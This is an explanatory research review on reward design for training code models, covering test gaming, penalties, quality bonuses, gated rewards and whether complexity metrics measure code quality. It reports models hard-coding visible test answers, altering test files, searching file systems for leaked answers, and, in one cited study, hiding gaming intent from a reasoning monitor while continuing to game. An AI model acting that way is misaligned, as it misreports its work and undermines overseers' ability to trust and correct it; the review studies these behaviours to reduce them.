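The behaviour also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the team showed models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Among a Qwen coding model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that gamed them rose from 4% to 41% after imitation and reinforcement learning. A language model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial. The gaming mostly consisted of hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, which a model can learn to do without receiving partial credit.

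*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a small experiment with GRPO. The share of outputs that the automatic checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of outputs that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. That model had also first been trained to imitate data, and more than half of its accepted outputs were already wrong before reinforcement learning.

### The missing comparison

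None of these experiments trained the same model once with a binary reward and once with a per-test reward, then compared how often each version gamed the tests. Li and colleagues changed only the reward, but measured pass@k rather than gaming. *X-Coder* measured gaming only with partial credit, and Khalifa and colleagues measured it only with a binary reward. Their gaming rates of 8.6% and 96% can't be compared, because the models had different tasks and different opportunities to cheat. The claim that partial credit leads to more gaming than a binary reward is therefore plausible but untested.

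A fair experiment would need several tests per task, some of them visible, and a separate way to recognise gaming. *Countdown-Code* has the separate check, but its reward depends on a single pass-or-fail result. Rajan also lists CATCH, a 2026 testbed for reward hacking in code training, among environments built so that researchers know when gaming has occurred.

### What current agents do

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unseen problems in an environment that contained no leaked answers. Nearly all the models looked for answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, for example in the project's history or elsewhere in the file system. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments where answers did leak. That would explain the behaviour, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't vary how the models were trained.

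*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent, Claude Code, had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points.

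Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. Some of it was plainly gaming, including a supposed compiler that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But a gap can also appear when an agent builds each feature without gaming the tests and fails to make the features work together. Khalifa and colleagues warn that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't prove gaming, since ordinary mistakes have the same effect.

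The results fit both explanations. Weaker models had larger gaps, as expected if the problem is partly a lack of skill. Larger programs also had larger gaps, with the 90th percentile of the gap rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though individual results varied widely. *SpecBench* is strong evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from gaming.

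Wrong solutions can also be rare among those that pass the tests. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE, another benchmark of software tasks, and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. This is a lower bound because Rajan counted only clear violations of the instructions.

### Hidden tests and stronger suites

Hiding the tests makes it harder to hardcode their answers. A designer who wants partial credit can also leave the public samples out of the reward. Programs like the 59 in *X-Coder* that failed every hidden test would then get no reward, even if the reward is the fraction of tests passed. A program that always gives the same answer could still get partial credit on hidden tests, so the tests need varied expected outputs.

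Agents with file access need further restrictions, because they might find the hidden tests or change the visible ones. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the code that checks solutions in files the agent can't edit.

Hidden tests are less useful for telling gaming apart from honest mistakes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting gaming by coding agents. A language model that read the solutions was very good at spotting clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests are still useful in a reward, because they catch wrong programs whether the cause is gaming or an honest mistake.

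*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of stronger tests. The system extracts the limits on valid inputs from the problem description. It then writes a program that generates typical, extreme and complicated inputs, discards invalid ones, and runs a known correct solution to get the expected outputs. To keep training fast, it selects a smaller set of tests that still catches many errors. In the paper's evaluation, the best version caught more than nine in ten wrong solutions.

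Models trained with these tests scored 3 to 5% higher on standard benchmarks than the baseline. This looks better than Zhang's result, but the experiments differ. Ye and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on contest problems, thousands of which originally had five tests or fewer. Contest problems also need tests with large inputs to catch slow programs, while speed matters less for basic Python exercises. The higher scores show that better tests can help training, but they don't measure whether models gamed the tests less.

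### Checking repairs by running them

New tests can also be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write tests to reject patches known to be wrong, the reference patch failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Like the mislabelled tests in *X-Coder*, such tests would do the most harm under a binary reward.

Using another model to judge the tests didn't solve the problem. Its verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch were often incorrect. Of the 61 that Rajan could check by running the code, 30 were wrong. In one run, the judge classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

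A more reliable method is to check that each new test passes on the reference patch and fails on the wrong patch it is meant to block. Rajan later used this method on 324 wrong fixes from the training set described above and found working tests for 290. The method requires a correct reference patch, and a test that blocks one wrong patch may miss another. Even after engineers had spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro V2's tasks or removing bad ones, Rajan's attacking model found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

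### Penalties for detected gaming

Penalties lower the reward when a separate check detects gaming, without changing the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has altered a file, so comparing files is enough to detect gaming. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for such answers from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought gaming below 20% while the share of correct answers kept rising, and larger penalties worked better. On HumanEval, the gaming rate also fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

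The penalties worked in these experiments even though a detected shortcut still earned more than an honest failure. In a group with two correct programs, two shortcuts and four failures, the shortcuts earn 0.25 when p = 0.75. That is below the group mean of 0.31, so training makes them less likely. When p = 0.25, they earn 0.75, which is above the mean of 0.44. This may explain why larger penalties did better.

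These penalties don't help when a group has no correct program. The table shows the GRPO advantages in a group of two shortcuts and six failures, where each failure earns a reward of 0.

| Reward for a detected shortcut | Advantage of each shortcut | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

When every solution in a group fails except those that use a shortcut, lowering the shortcut's reward from 1 to 0.25 changes nothing, because division by the standard deviation σ cancels the reduction. A reward of 0 stops training from reinforcing the shortcut, and a negative reward makes the shortcut less likely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, proved that a reward of −1 exactly reverses the advantages in such a group. If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, the equivalent reward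 is 2b − a.

They also studied how to use a reliable check when running it on every program is impractical. If k of the G programs in a group pass and the rest fail, each passing program has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). In a group of 16, that is +3.87 when one program passes and +0.58 when 12 do. An undetected shortcut is therefore reinforced most when few other programs pass, so their method checks groups with the fewest passes first.

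They tested the method on LeetCode problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already gaming in about a quarter of its attempts. The budget allowed them to check a third of the passing programs. Gaming fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order with the same penalty and budget rule, the gaming rate was still between 36% and 52% at the end. The targeted method also used about half as many checks, because fewer programs passed as gaming declined.

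Both experiments depended on a check that rarely made mistakes. In most software projects, the available check is a larger test suite, and a genuine solution attempt can fail it because of one overlooked case. If that attempt receives −1, it ranks below a program that fails every test and receives 0. Strong penalties therefore make more sense when there is direct evidence of gaming, such as an altered test file.

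Removing examples of gaming before reinforcement learning can avoid the need for penalties. When Khalifa and colleagues took gaming solutions out of the data the model first imitated, gaming stayed near zero throughout training. The share of correct answers reached about 78%, higher than with any other remedy they tried. Telling the model not to alter the tests also reduced gaming, but with the strictest wording the share of correct answers fell to zero.

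The effect of a penalty also depends on what it applies to. Khalifa and colleagues cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues found that a model trained under strong pressure not to reveal gaming in its written reasoning learned to hide its intent and kept gaming at a high rate.

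## The case for a bonus for clean or simple code

Both sides of the dispute over partial credit agree that the model should learn to pass every test, but supporters of a quality bonus think that isn't enough. A test checks only a program's output, so it can't distinguish two programs with the same output, even if one is much harder to understand. Programmers have to read, change and trust code long after it first works, and a reward based only on test results doesn't encourage the model to write code that makes this easier.

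### What training on tests alone leaves out

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) collects evidence that working code often has other faults. Static analysers found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 programs by ChatGPT. On BaxBench, a security benchmark, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. Code by agents was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects. Some of these results come from old models, and Kadam found that the more capable of thirteen current models write cleaner and safer code by default. Part of the problem may shrink without a bonus, but the best agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, another security benchmark.

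*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that programs that passed the tests on LiveCodeBench problems had somewhat better maintainability scores on average but were also longer. Higher correctness did not consistently go with lower complexity or fewer warnings.

Training on test results alone can widen the gap between passing tests and being secure. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write database queries and rewarded only test results. The share of programs that passed every test rose from 65% to 87%, while the share without a detected security flaw fell from 88% to 6%. The usual flaw in such code is pasting a user's input straight into the query, which gives the right result on ordinary inputs but lets an attacker type in database commands. The effect was much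 smaller on the other two sets of tasks, where test-only training slightly lowered an already low share of clean programs.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs in contest programs and saw a different side effect. When rewarded for passing the tests, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, even though they had instructed it not to in the prompt. A correct rewrite can still be a poor bug fix, because the program's owner no longer recognises the code.

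### What a quality score computes

The oldest of the common metrics is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. Draw a function as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move to the next step. With E arrows and N nodes, the complexity is

M = E − N + 2

For ordinary code this equals the number of decision points plus one. Here is a function that looks up the price of a ticket:

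```python
def price(kind):
    if kind == "child":
        return 5
    elif kind == "student":
        return 8
    elif kind == "senior":
        return 7
    else:
        return 12
```

It has three decisions, so its complexity is 4. The graph gives the same answer. There are three conditions, four return statements and a common exit, which makes eight nodes. Two arrows leave each condition and one leaves each return statement, which makes ten arrows, and 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. The second version does the same thing with a table:

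```python
PRICES = {"child": 5, "student": 8, "senior": 7}

def price(kind):
    return PRICES.get(kind, 12)
```

This function has no decisions, so its complexity is 1. The program still distinguishes four cases, but three of them are now in the data, which the metric doesn't count.

Halstead volume, from 1977, measures size by counting symbols. Operators are symbols such as + and =, and operands are the names and values they act on. If a program contains N symbols in total and n different ones, its volume is

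V = N × log₂ n

The line `x = x + 1` has two operators and three operands, so N is 5. It uses four distinct symbols (=, +, x and 1), so V = 5 × log₂ 4 = 10.

The Maintainability Index combines volume, cyclomatic complexity and lines of code into one figure from 0 to 100, where higher is better. *PreMaQ* (2026), a method for predicting the quality of code before a model writes it, uses this index as one of its two quality measures. In a common version, with V for volume, M for cyclomatic complexity and L for the number of lines, the formula is

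MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 M − 16.2 ln L) / 171

with negative results set to 0. A ten-line function with a volume of 100 and a complexity of 4 scores about 64. Doubling its lines would cost 6.6 points and doubling its volume 2.1, while an extra decision would cost only 0.13. A model paid for this index would therefore gain far more by writing fewer lines than by removing branches.

Cognitive Complexity, a metric from the software company SonarSource, is meant to measure how hard code is to follow. Each branch or loop adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it. Each `else`, `elif` or run of the same logical operator adds 1 regardless of nesting. Three `if` statements score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 in a row and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 when nested, while their cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

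Other scores count an analyser's warnings. Pylint, a popular analyser for Python, reports errors, lesser warnings, suggestions for restructuring and breaches of style conventions. Its standard score is

10 − 10 × (5 × errors + all other messages) / statements

A program with 20 statements and two minor messages scores 9. Because the formula divides by the number of statements, adding 20 harmless statements would raise the score to 9.5. A score based on the total number of warnings would instead favour short programs.

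### Paying for more complexity

Most quality bonuses reward low complexity. A bonus for high complexity would be easy to earn without solving anything, since every `if` statement that checks whether a number equals itself raises cyclomatic complexity by one. The argument for such a bonus is that hard problems often need elaborate programs, so elaborate code could be a sign of skill. The passing programs in *Beyond Functional Correctness* were also longer than the failing ones.

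Rewarding complexity makes more sense for tasks than for solutions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model without human-written tasks. The model proposes small Python programs and then solves puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. Complex programs might make harder puzzles, so the team tried adding a complexity bonus, based on Halstead's metrics and a maintainability measure, to the reward for proposing tasks. The paper lists the bonus among several ideas that were not particularly helpful. It gives no separate results for the bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus failed to produce more complex programs or whether complex programs were no better for training.

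In a related attempt, the same team required some new programs to build on earlier ones, so that the tasks would gradually get harder. The model often wrote a program that simply returned the earlier program's result, which made the code look more complex without making the puzzle harder.

### Rewarding fewer warnings

Robeyns and Aitchison wanted a score that covers more than complexity. Their analyser combines existing tools, including Pylint, with checks they wrote themselves, and follows a list of weaknesses from an industry body, the Consortium for Information & Software Quality. It looks for overly complex functions, unused code, missing documentation, unsafe handling of data, slow operations inside loops and careless error handling, among other things. Each finding has one of five severities, and the analyser adds them up with these weights:

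W = 0.5 × info + 1 × low + 2.5 × medium + 5 × high + 10 × critical

The quality score is then

q = 1 / (1 + W)

The first warning costs the most. One medium warning lowers the score from 1 to 0.29, and a second lowers it only to 0.17.

The full reward weights correct formatting at 0.2, the pass rate at 0.3 and quality at 0.5. The table shows the reward for a well-formatted program.

| Warnings | W | Quality score | Reward if all tests pass | Reward if all tests fail |
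|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| One info | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| One low | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| One medium | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| One high | 5 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| One critical | 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

A correct program scores higher than a clean program that fails every test only if W is below 1.5, so the correct program can have one low-severity warning but not two.

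Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models with GRPO, both with and without the quality term. They used 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated, because the standard exercises are too simple to raise issues such as error handling or password storage. These are the results on problems held back from training.

| Model | Correctness without bonus | Correctness with bonus | Quality without bonus | Quality with bonus |
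|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.567 | 0.690 | 0.766 | 0.878 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.601 | 0.609 | 0.859 | 0.894 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.305 | 0.217 | 0.791 | 0.864 |

The quality score rose for all three models. Correctness rose clearly for Qwen and hardly changed for Llama, but it fell by more than a quarter for OLMo, the smallest model. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that the bonus did not harm correctness, but this is true only of the two larger models.

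The weights help explain OLMo's result. Its gain in quality added 0.5 × 0.073, or 0.037, to the reward, and its loss in correctness subtracted 0.3 × 0.088, or 0.026. Together these changes raised the reward even though the model got worse at the task. After training, OLMo's average total reward was 0.631. It would have received more by always writing a well-formatted program that did nothing, provided the analyser found no problems in it.

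Robeyns and Aitchison checked whether the models had merely learned to score well on the analyser by showing people pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order and without labels, and asking which was higher quality. The reviewers preferred the code from the model trained with the bonus in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). In one published example, that model's version has no unused import, states the types of its input and output, and handles empty input first.

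This is the best direct evidence for the bonus, because the reviewers didn't use the analyser's score. But it covers only one of the three models, and the reviewers just picked the program that looked better. They didn't have to change the code or find a fault in it, so the result doesn't show how closely the score tracks human understanding. The bonus also required no extra compute after training, since the code was shorter on average, and the analyser took less than a second per program during training.

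### Requiring no defects at all

REAL, the method that Yao and colleagues developed, uses a simpler quality score, which is 1 if a detector finds no defects and 0 if it finds any. To detect security flaws, it traces whether a user's input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without a safeguard on the way. To judge maintainability, it runs MyPy, a tool that reports missing or inconsistent type annotations (notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds). The reward is

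R = α × q + (1 − α) × pass rate

and a program that doesn't run gets −1 instead. REAL averages the two terms, so α is 0.5.

The team needed both terms because, in early experiments with the quality reward alone, the model learned to write empty programs or programs with only comments, since these have no defects. A penalty for code that doesn't run can't prevent this, because an empty program runs without errors.

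They then trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO on several sets of tasks. The table shows the largest model's results on SafeSQL, a set of database queries, and APPS+, a set of programming problems checked with MyPy. All figures are percentages of test tasks.

| Reward | SafeSQL: passes tests | SafeSQL: no defects | SafeSQL: both | APPS+: passes tests | APPS+: no defects | APPS+: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
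| Before training | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Tests only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Quality only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| REAL | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

On APPS+, the bonus raised the share of defect-free programs from 15% with test-only training to 92%, without lowering correctness. On SafeSQL, it lowered correctness by about one percentage point, or one task out of 85. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt raised the share of defect-free APPS+ programs only from 16% to 23% and slightly lowered correctness.

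The size of these gains also reflects how easy the checks are to satisfy. A model that starts adding type annotations to every function can eliminate a large class of MyPy errors without otherwise changing how it writes code. The same detector produced both the reward and the final scores, so the table can't show whether the programs improved on other measures of quality.

REAL's drawback was clearer on SecCodePLT+, a set of varied security tasks. The 7-billion-weight model trained with REAL passed the tests on 76% of tasks, while one trained to imitate safe reference solutions passed on 87%. The REAL model still met both requirements more often, on 62% of tasks against 46%. For the smallest model, with half a billion weights, imitation scored higher on this combined measure too.

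When the smallest model was trained with the quality reward alone, 99.8% of its APPS+ programs had no defects, but the share that passed the tests fell from 20% to 4%. The largest model lost only about two percentage points under the same reward.

REAL's formula has the same weakness as Robeyns and Aitchison's. A clean program that passes no tests earns 0.5, as much as a fully correct program with one missing annotation, and a clean program that passes half the tests earns 0.75. Yet REAL's models kept learning to solve the tasks. The quality reward levelled off earlier than the test reward, and once nearly every program is clean, the quality term is almost the same for all of them, so the remaining differences in reward come from the tests. Adding the two rewards is riskier when a model can keep improving its quality score but rarely solves the task, as was the case with OLMo.

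Analysers might also help models write correct code, because they give a signal when every program fails the tests. Ouyang and colleagues trained four models on hard problems with either a static-checking reward or a test reward. They call static checking a strong alternative to tests, and for some models it cut training time by up to half. But the accuracy results were mixed. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 88.4% to 91.5% with the test reward and fell to 85.4% with static checking. DiffuCoder, which writes code by repeatedly refining a whole draft, rose from 65.2% to 67.7% with static checking and fell to 59.1% with tests. Many of the other differences were only a problem or two. The experiment measured only correctness, so it doesn't show whether the code became cleaner.

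### A weighted sum or a gate

To prevent clean but wrong programs from earning a high reward, a designer can pay the bonus only to programs that pass every test. This is a gate. Let c be 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and let q be its quality score, from 0 to 1. The two designs are

sum: R = a × c + b × q

gate: R = c × (1 + λ × q)

where a, b and λ are constants above zero. With the gate, every failed program earns 0 and every correct one earns at least 1, whatever the value of λ. A sum can also keep correct programs on top. The worst correct program earns a and the best failed one earns b, so it is enough to make a larger than b. Robeyns and Aitchison's weights of 0.3 and 0.5 do the reverse.

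With safe weights, a correct program always scores highest if the group has one, but a sum can still reinforce an empty program when the whole group fails. Suppose all eight programs for a task fail, and seven draw the same warning while the eighth is empty and draws none. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the empty program gets an advantage of +2.65 however small b is. With a gate, all eight earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

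Some designers multiply the two scores, so R = c × q. This gate is harsher because a correct program with poor quality gets almost no reward. The table shows the GRPO advantages in a group of four well-formatted programs, using Robeyns and Aitchison's quality score and weights, with λ set to 1.

| Program | Weighted sum | Gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no warnings | +1.41 | +1.37 | +1.66 |
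| Correct, one medium warning | −0.12 | +0.54 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, no warnings | +0.12 | −0.96 | −0.79 |
| Wrong, one medium warning | −1.41 | −0.96 | −0.79 |

The sum makes the clean failure more likely and the correct program with a warning less likely. The gate makes both correct programs more likely. The product ranks the programs in the same order as the gate, but it still makes the correct program with a warning less likely, because that program's reward of 0.29 is just below the group's average.

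*CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark for generated code, analyses quality only for solutions that pass every test. It also doesn't combine its quality measures into one score, because the data can't justify any particular weights. A reward has to be a single number, so its designer has to choose weights, but giving the quality bonus only to solutions that pass every test at least removes the need to weigh warnings against failed tests.

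### Experiments that compare them

The most thorough comparison used speed as the quality term. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 contest problems and ranked each program's speed against human contestants' solutions. They kept the training algorithm the same and varied how the reward combined correctness and speed. In the table, a fast program is correct and ranks among the fastest 30% of human solutions.

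| Reward | Correct (%) | Correct and fast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, same tests | 46.9 | 9.3 |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum of correctness and speed | 35.8 | 15.1 |
| Gate, with a speed threshold | 47.6 | 17.8 |
| Gate, with a continuous speed score | 47.6 | 12.7 |
| One reward for being both correct and fast | 46.2 | 19.1 |

Adding the speed reward to the correctness reward lowered correctness by 11 points compared with training on correctness alone, and it produced fewer fast programs than a gate with a threshold. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to fast but wrong programs, which still earn part of the reward under a sum. In three other comparisons, correctness was 4 to 8 points higher with a gate than with a sum. The model trained on speed alone ended up solving no problems, much like REAL's early models, which produced empty programs.

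Among the gated rewards, a continuous speed score worked less well than a threshold. Chambon and colleagues suspect that the threshold filters out random variation in running time. Code analysers give the same result every time, so a continuous score might work better for warnings than for speed. Reducing the share of the reward that depended on speed made the programs slower without improving correctness any further.

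Damani and colleagues tested a bonus for code that looks as if a person wrote it. They trained a discriminator network to tell human solutions from the model's, and multiplied the test result by the discriminator's estimate of how likely a solution was to be human-written. On the bug-fixing tasks, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as those of human programmers. Adding the two terms worked about as well as multiplying them. Damani and colleagues suggest this is because edits that stay close to the original program are more likely to resemble human fixes, so even a sum encourages small edits.

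The product did much better in Countdown-Code, the environment in which a model can pass by altering the test file. When a model does this, the sum still gives it the full point for passing, even if the discriminator rates the solution as almost certainly not genuine, whereas the product gives it almost nothing. Damani and colleagues reduced gaming to about 1% this way, while it stayed above 96% in models trained on the test result alone. A plain gate would not have helped, because altering the test makes c equal to 1, and the program then gets a reward of at least 1 whatever its quality. The product can protect against bad tests as well as bad code, provided the quality score is low for programs that game the tests.

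*Absolute Zero*, by contrast, tried several ways of adding and multiplying reward terms for the model that proposes tasks, and found that simple addition gave the most stable training, possibly because the rewards varied less. The proposed tasks had no test suite to pass, so this result is weak evidence about gates for finished programs.

None of these experiments gated a bonus for low complexity or few warnings. The results for speed suggest that a gate would protect correctness there too, because a program can score well on any of these measures without solving the task. Complexity may need a gate even more than speed does, because an empty program has the lowest possible complexity. Kadam cites a study in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index.

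### Limits of a gate

Gating a bonus on correctness brings back the main drawback of the binary reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, recommends gating rewards for good behaviour this way, but warns that the gate leaves the model without a signal on tasks where hardly any answer is correct. This matters little for a quality bonus, which is meant to improve code that already works. But a designer who hoped to use analyser warnings as extra feedback on hard tasks would lose that feedback.

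On easy tasks, a gate can give quality too much influence. Suppose all four programs in a group are correct, and one has a single warning at the lowest level, info. The three clean programs get a GRPO advantage of +0.58 and the other gets −1.73, the same values that three wrong answers and one syntax error got on CodeRL's scale. Lowering λ doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the difference. As the model solves more of its training tasks, a growing share of the updates would then depend on minor style issues. If the group mean is subtracted without dividing, as Chambon and colleagues did, a small difference in reward produces only a small difference in advantage.

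Partial credit complicates a gate as well. If a designer replaces c with the pass rate p, the reward becomes

R = p × (1 + λ × q)

and a clean program that fails one test can overtake a correct program with many warnings. With ten tests and λ = 0.5, the near miss earns up to 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, while a correct program with a quality score near 0 earns about 1. To rule this out with m tests, λ has to be smaller than 1/(m − 1), which is about 0.11 for ten tests and 0.01 for a hundred.

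The alternative is to keep partial credit but give the bonus only above some pass rate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared the two approaches for a different secondary goal, shorter answers. Multiplying and gating are mathematically equivalent in its method when the task reward is 0 or 1. With graded rewards, multiplying shortened the model's answers while keeping its performance, whereas gates with fixed thresholds did worse and made the answers too short. For code, full correctness is a threshold with a clear meaning, unlike a cutoff on a graded score, so a designer can give partial credit for tests and still reserve the quality bonus for programs that pass them all.

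## Do complexity metrics measure code quality?

A gate limits which programs can earn a quality bonus, but it doesn't make the quality score more accurate. "Quality" could mean that code has fewer defects, that programmers understand it faster, or that it takes less work to test and change. Researchers have checked complexity metrics against each of these, with different results, but many people still rely on the metrics. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a literature review, describes several studies that use cyclomatic complexity, Cognitive Complexity or Halstead's measures to judge code written by models.

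### Fewer defects

McCabe wanted a way to find modules that would be hard to test or maintain. He saw no obvious link between a module's length and its complexity, so he counted paths instead of lines and suggested splitting any module that scored above 10. Twelve years later, Shepperd, in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, collected the early attempts to test this idea and found little support for it.

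The best result for cyclomatic complexity came from 165 procedures in the Unix operating system, where it correlated strongly with errors. Shepperd noticed that the researchers seemed to have left out every procedure without errors, which may have exaggerated the correlation. Another team found that errors per thousand lines fell as complexity rose. In several studies, a plain count of lines did better than cyclomatic complexity. Shepperd concluded that for a large class of software, the metric is only a proxy for length.

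He also objected on theoretical grounds. A program without decisions has a complexity of 1, however long it is, and adding an `else` branch doesn't change the score. Of 26 well-known rules of good programming style, there are only two that always lower the score when followed.

Subroutines make complexity especially awkward to use as a reward. A function with eight decisions has a complexity of 9. Splitting those decisions among three functions raises the total to 11 but lowers the average to about 3.7. Rewarding a low total would therefore discourage helper functions, while rewarding a low average would encourage them, whether or not they make the program clearer.

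*What Does Control Flow Really Look Like?* (2012) adds that trivial code can score high, and that code with tangled jumps can get the same score as a well-structured alternative. These cases don't prove that the metric fails on ordinary code, since one can construct odd examples for any measure. Shepperd accepted this. The data on errors therefore matter more than these examples.

### The confound with size

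Suppose every line in a project has a 2% chance of containing a defect, and decisions cause no extra defects. Here are five functions from that project.

| Function | Lines | Decisions | Cyclomatic complexity | Expected defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 6 | 1.0 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 11 | 2.0 |
| D | 50 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| E | 50 | 9 | 10 | 1.0 |

B, D and E have the same length and the same expected defects, although their complexity ranges from 2 to 10. Comparing only A, B and C would hide this, because complexity and defects are perfectly correlated among those three. Training a model to write D instead of E would improve its score without preventing any defects.

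Dividing complexity by lines looks like an easy fix, but it doesn't work. A, B and C then score 0.20, 0.12 and 0.11, so the ratio still depends on length. A better method is a partial correlation, which removes from both complexity and defects whatever the number of lines already predicts:

r(C, D | L) = (r_CD − r_CL × r_DL) / √((1 − r_CL²)(1 − r_DL²))

Here r_CD is the ordinary correlation between complexity and defects, r_CL between complexity and lines, and r_DL between defects and lines.

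El Emam and colleagues made this objection in 2001 to research on classes, the units that group data and functions in object-oriented programs. Wilson (2011), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, relays their complaint that earlier validation studies had not controlled for class size. Gal Lalouche extended the doubt to code metrics in general in a thesis talk announced by the Taub Faculty of Computer Science (2017), arguing that most of the hundreds of proposed metrics track module size and that it isn't clear they offer much beyond a line count. Gil and Lalouche went further in a paper, concluding that the popular metrics are valid only to the extent that they correlate with size.

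Defenders of complexity metrics reply, first, that adjusting for size can remove a real effect. If handling one more case takes a decision and four extra lines, those lines are part of the decision's effect, and adjusting for them makes the decision look harmless. Tahir and Xiao (2021) consider it an open question how class size affects the link between metrics and defects.

The other reply is that cyclomatic complexity measures more than line count. In *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2015) found 33 earlier papers on the link between the two, most of which reported an R² above 0.5. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for.) Some of those figures came from totals or averages over many functions. In a 1984 study, researchers found no correlation across 517 pieces of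 one system. They then sorted the pieces into five groups by size and reported an R² of 0.94 for the five averages.

Landman and colleagues measured 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions individually. They found only a moderate linear correlation between length and complexity, because long functions vary a lot in complexity. The correlation rose when they added up the figures for whole files. They conclude that the complexity metric is not redundant and support its continued use. I think they are right about redundancy, but that doesn't show that the metric measures quality. Functions D and E have the same length but differ in complexity, and we can't infer anything about their defects from that difference.

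### Faster comprehension

The strongest evidence for any complexity metric concerns reading time. In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) searched for experiments on how people understand code and found ten with usable code and data, covering 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. For each experiment, they correlated the snippets' Cognitive Complexity with the average result for each snippet, then combined the correlations.

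| Outcome | Studies | Snippets | Combined correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | +0.54 | −0.03 to +0.94 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | +0.40 | −0.10 to +0.68 |
| Rating of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to +0.57 |
| Drop in brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to +0.20 |

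A good metric would have positive correlations in the first two rows and negative ones in the rest. Cognitive Complexity predicts time well and ratings fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of whether readers understood the code correctly. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people spend longer on difficult code until they get it right, in which case the difficulty wouldn't show up in the correctness figures.

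A correlation of 0.54 means that complexity accounts for about 29% of the variation in average reading time. The link is probably weaker for a single programmer, because averaging over many readers smooths out the differences between them. The analysis also didn't separate complexity from length, so some of the extra reading time may be due to length. Only two of the ten experiments included any snippet that scored above 15, SonarSource's default threshold for reporting a function as too complex.

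SonarSource checked whether developers in 22 open-source projects fixed the code that the metric flagged, and reported an acceptance rate of 77%. This shows that developers were willing to act on the warnings, but not that the new code was easier to understand.

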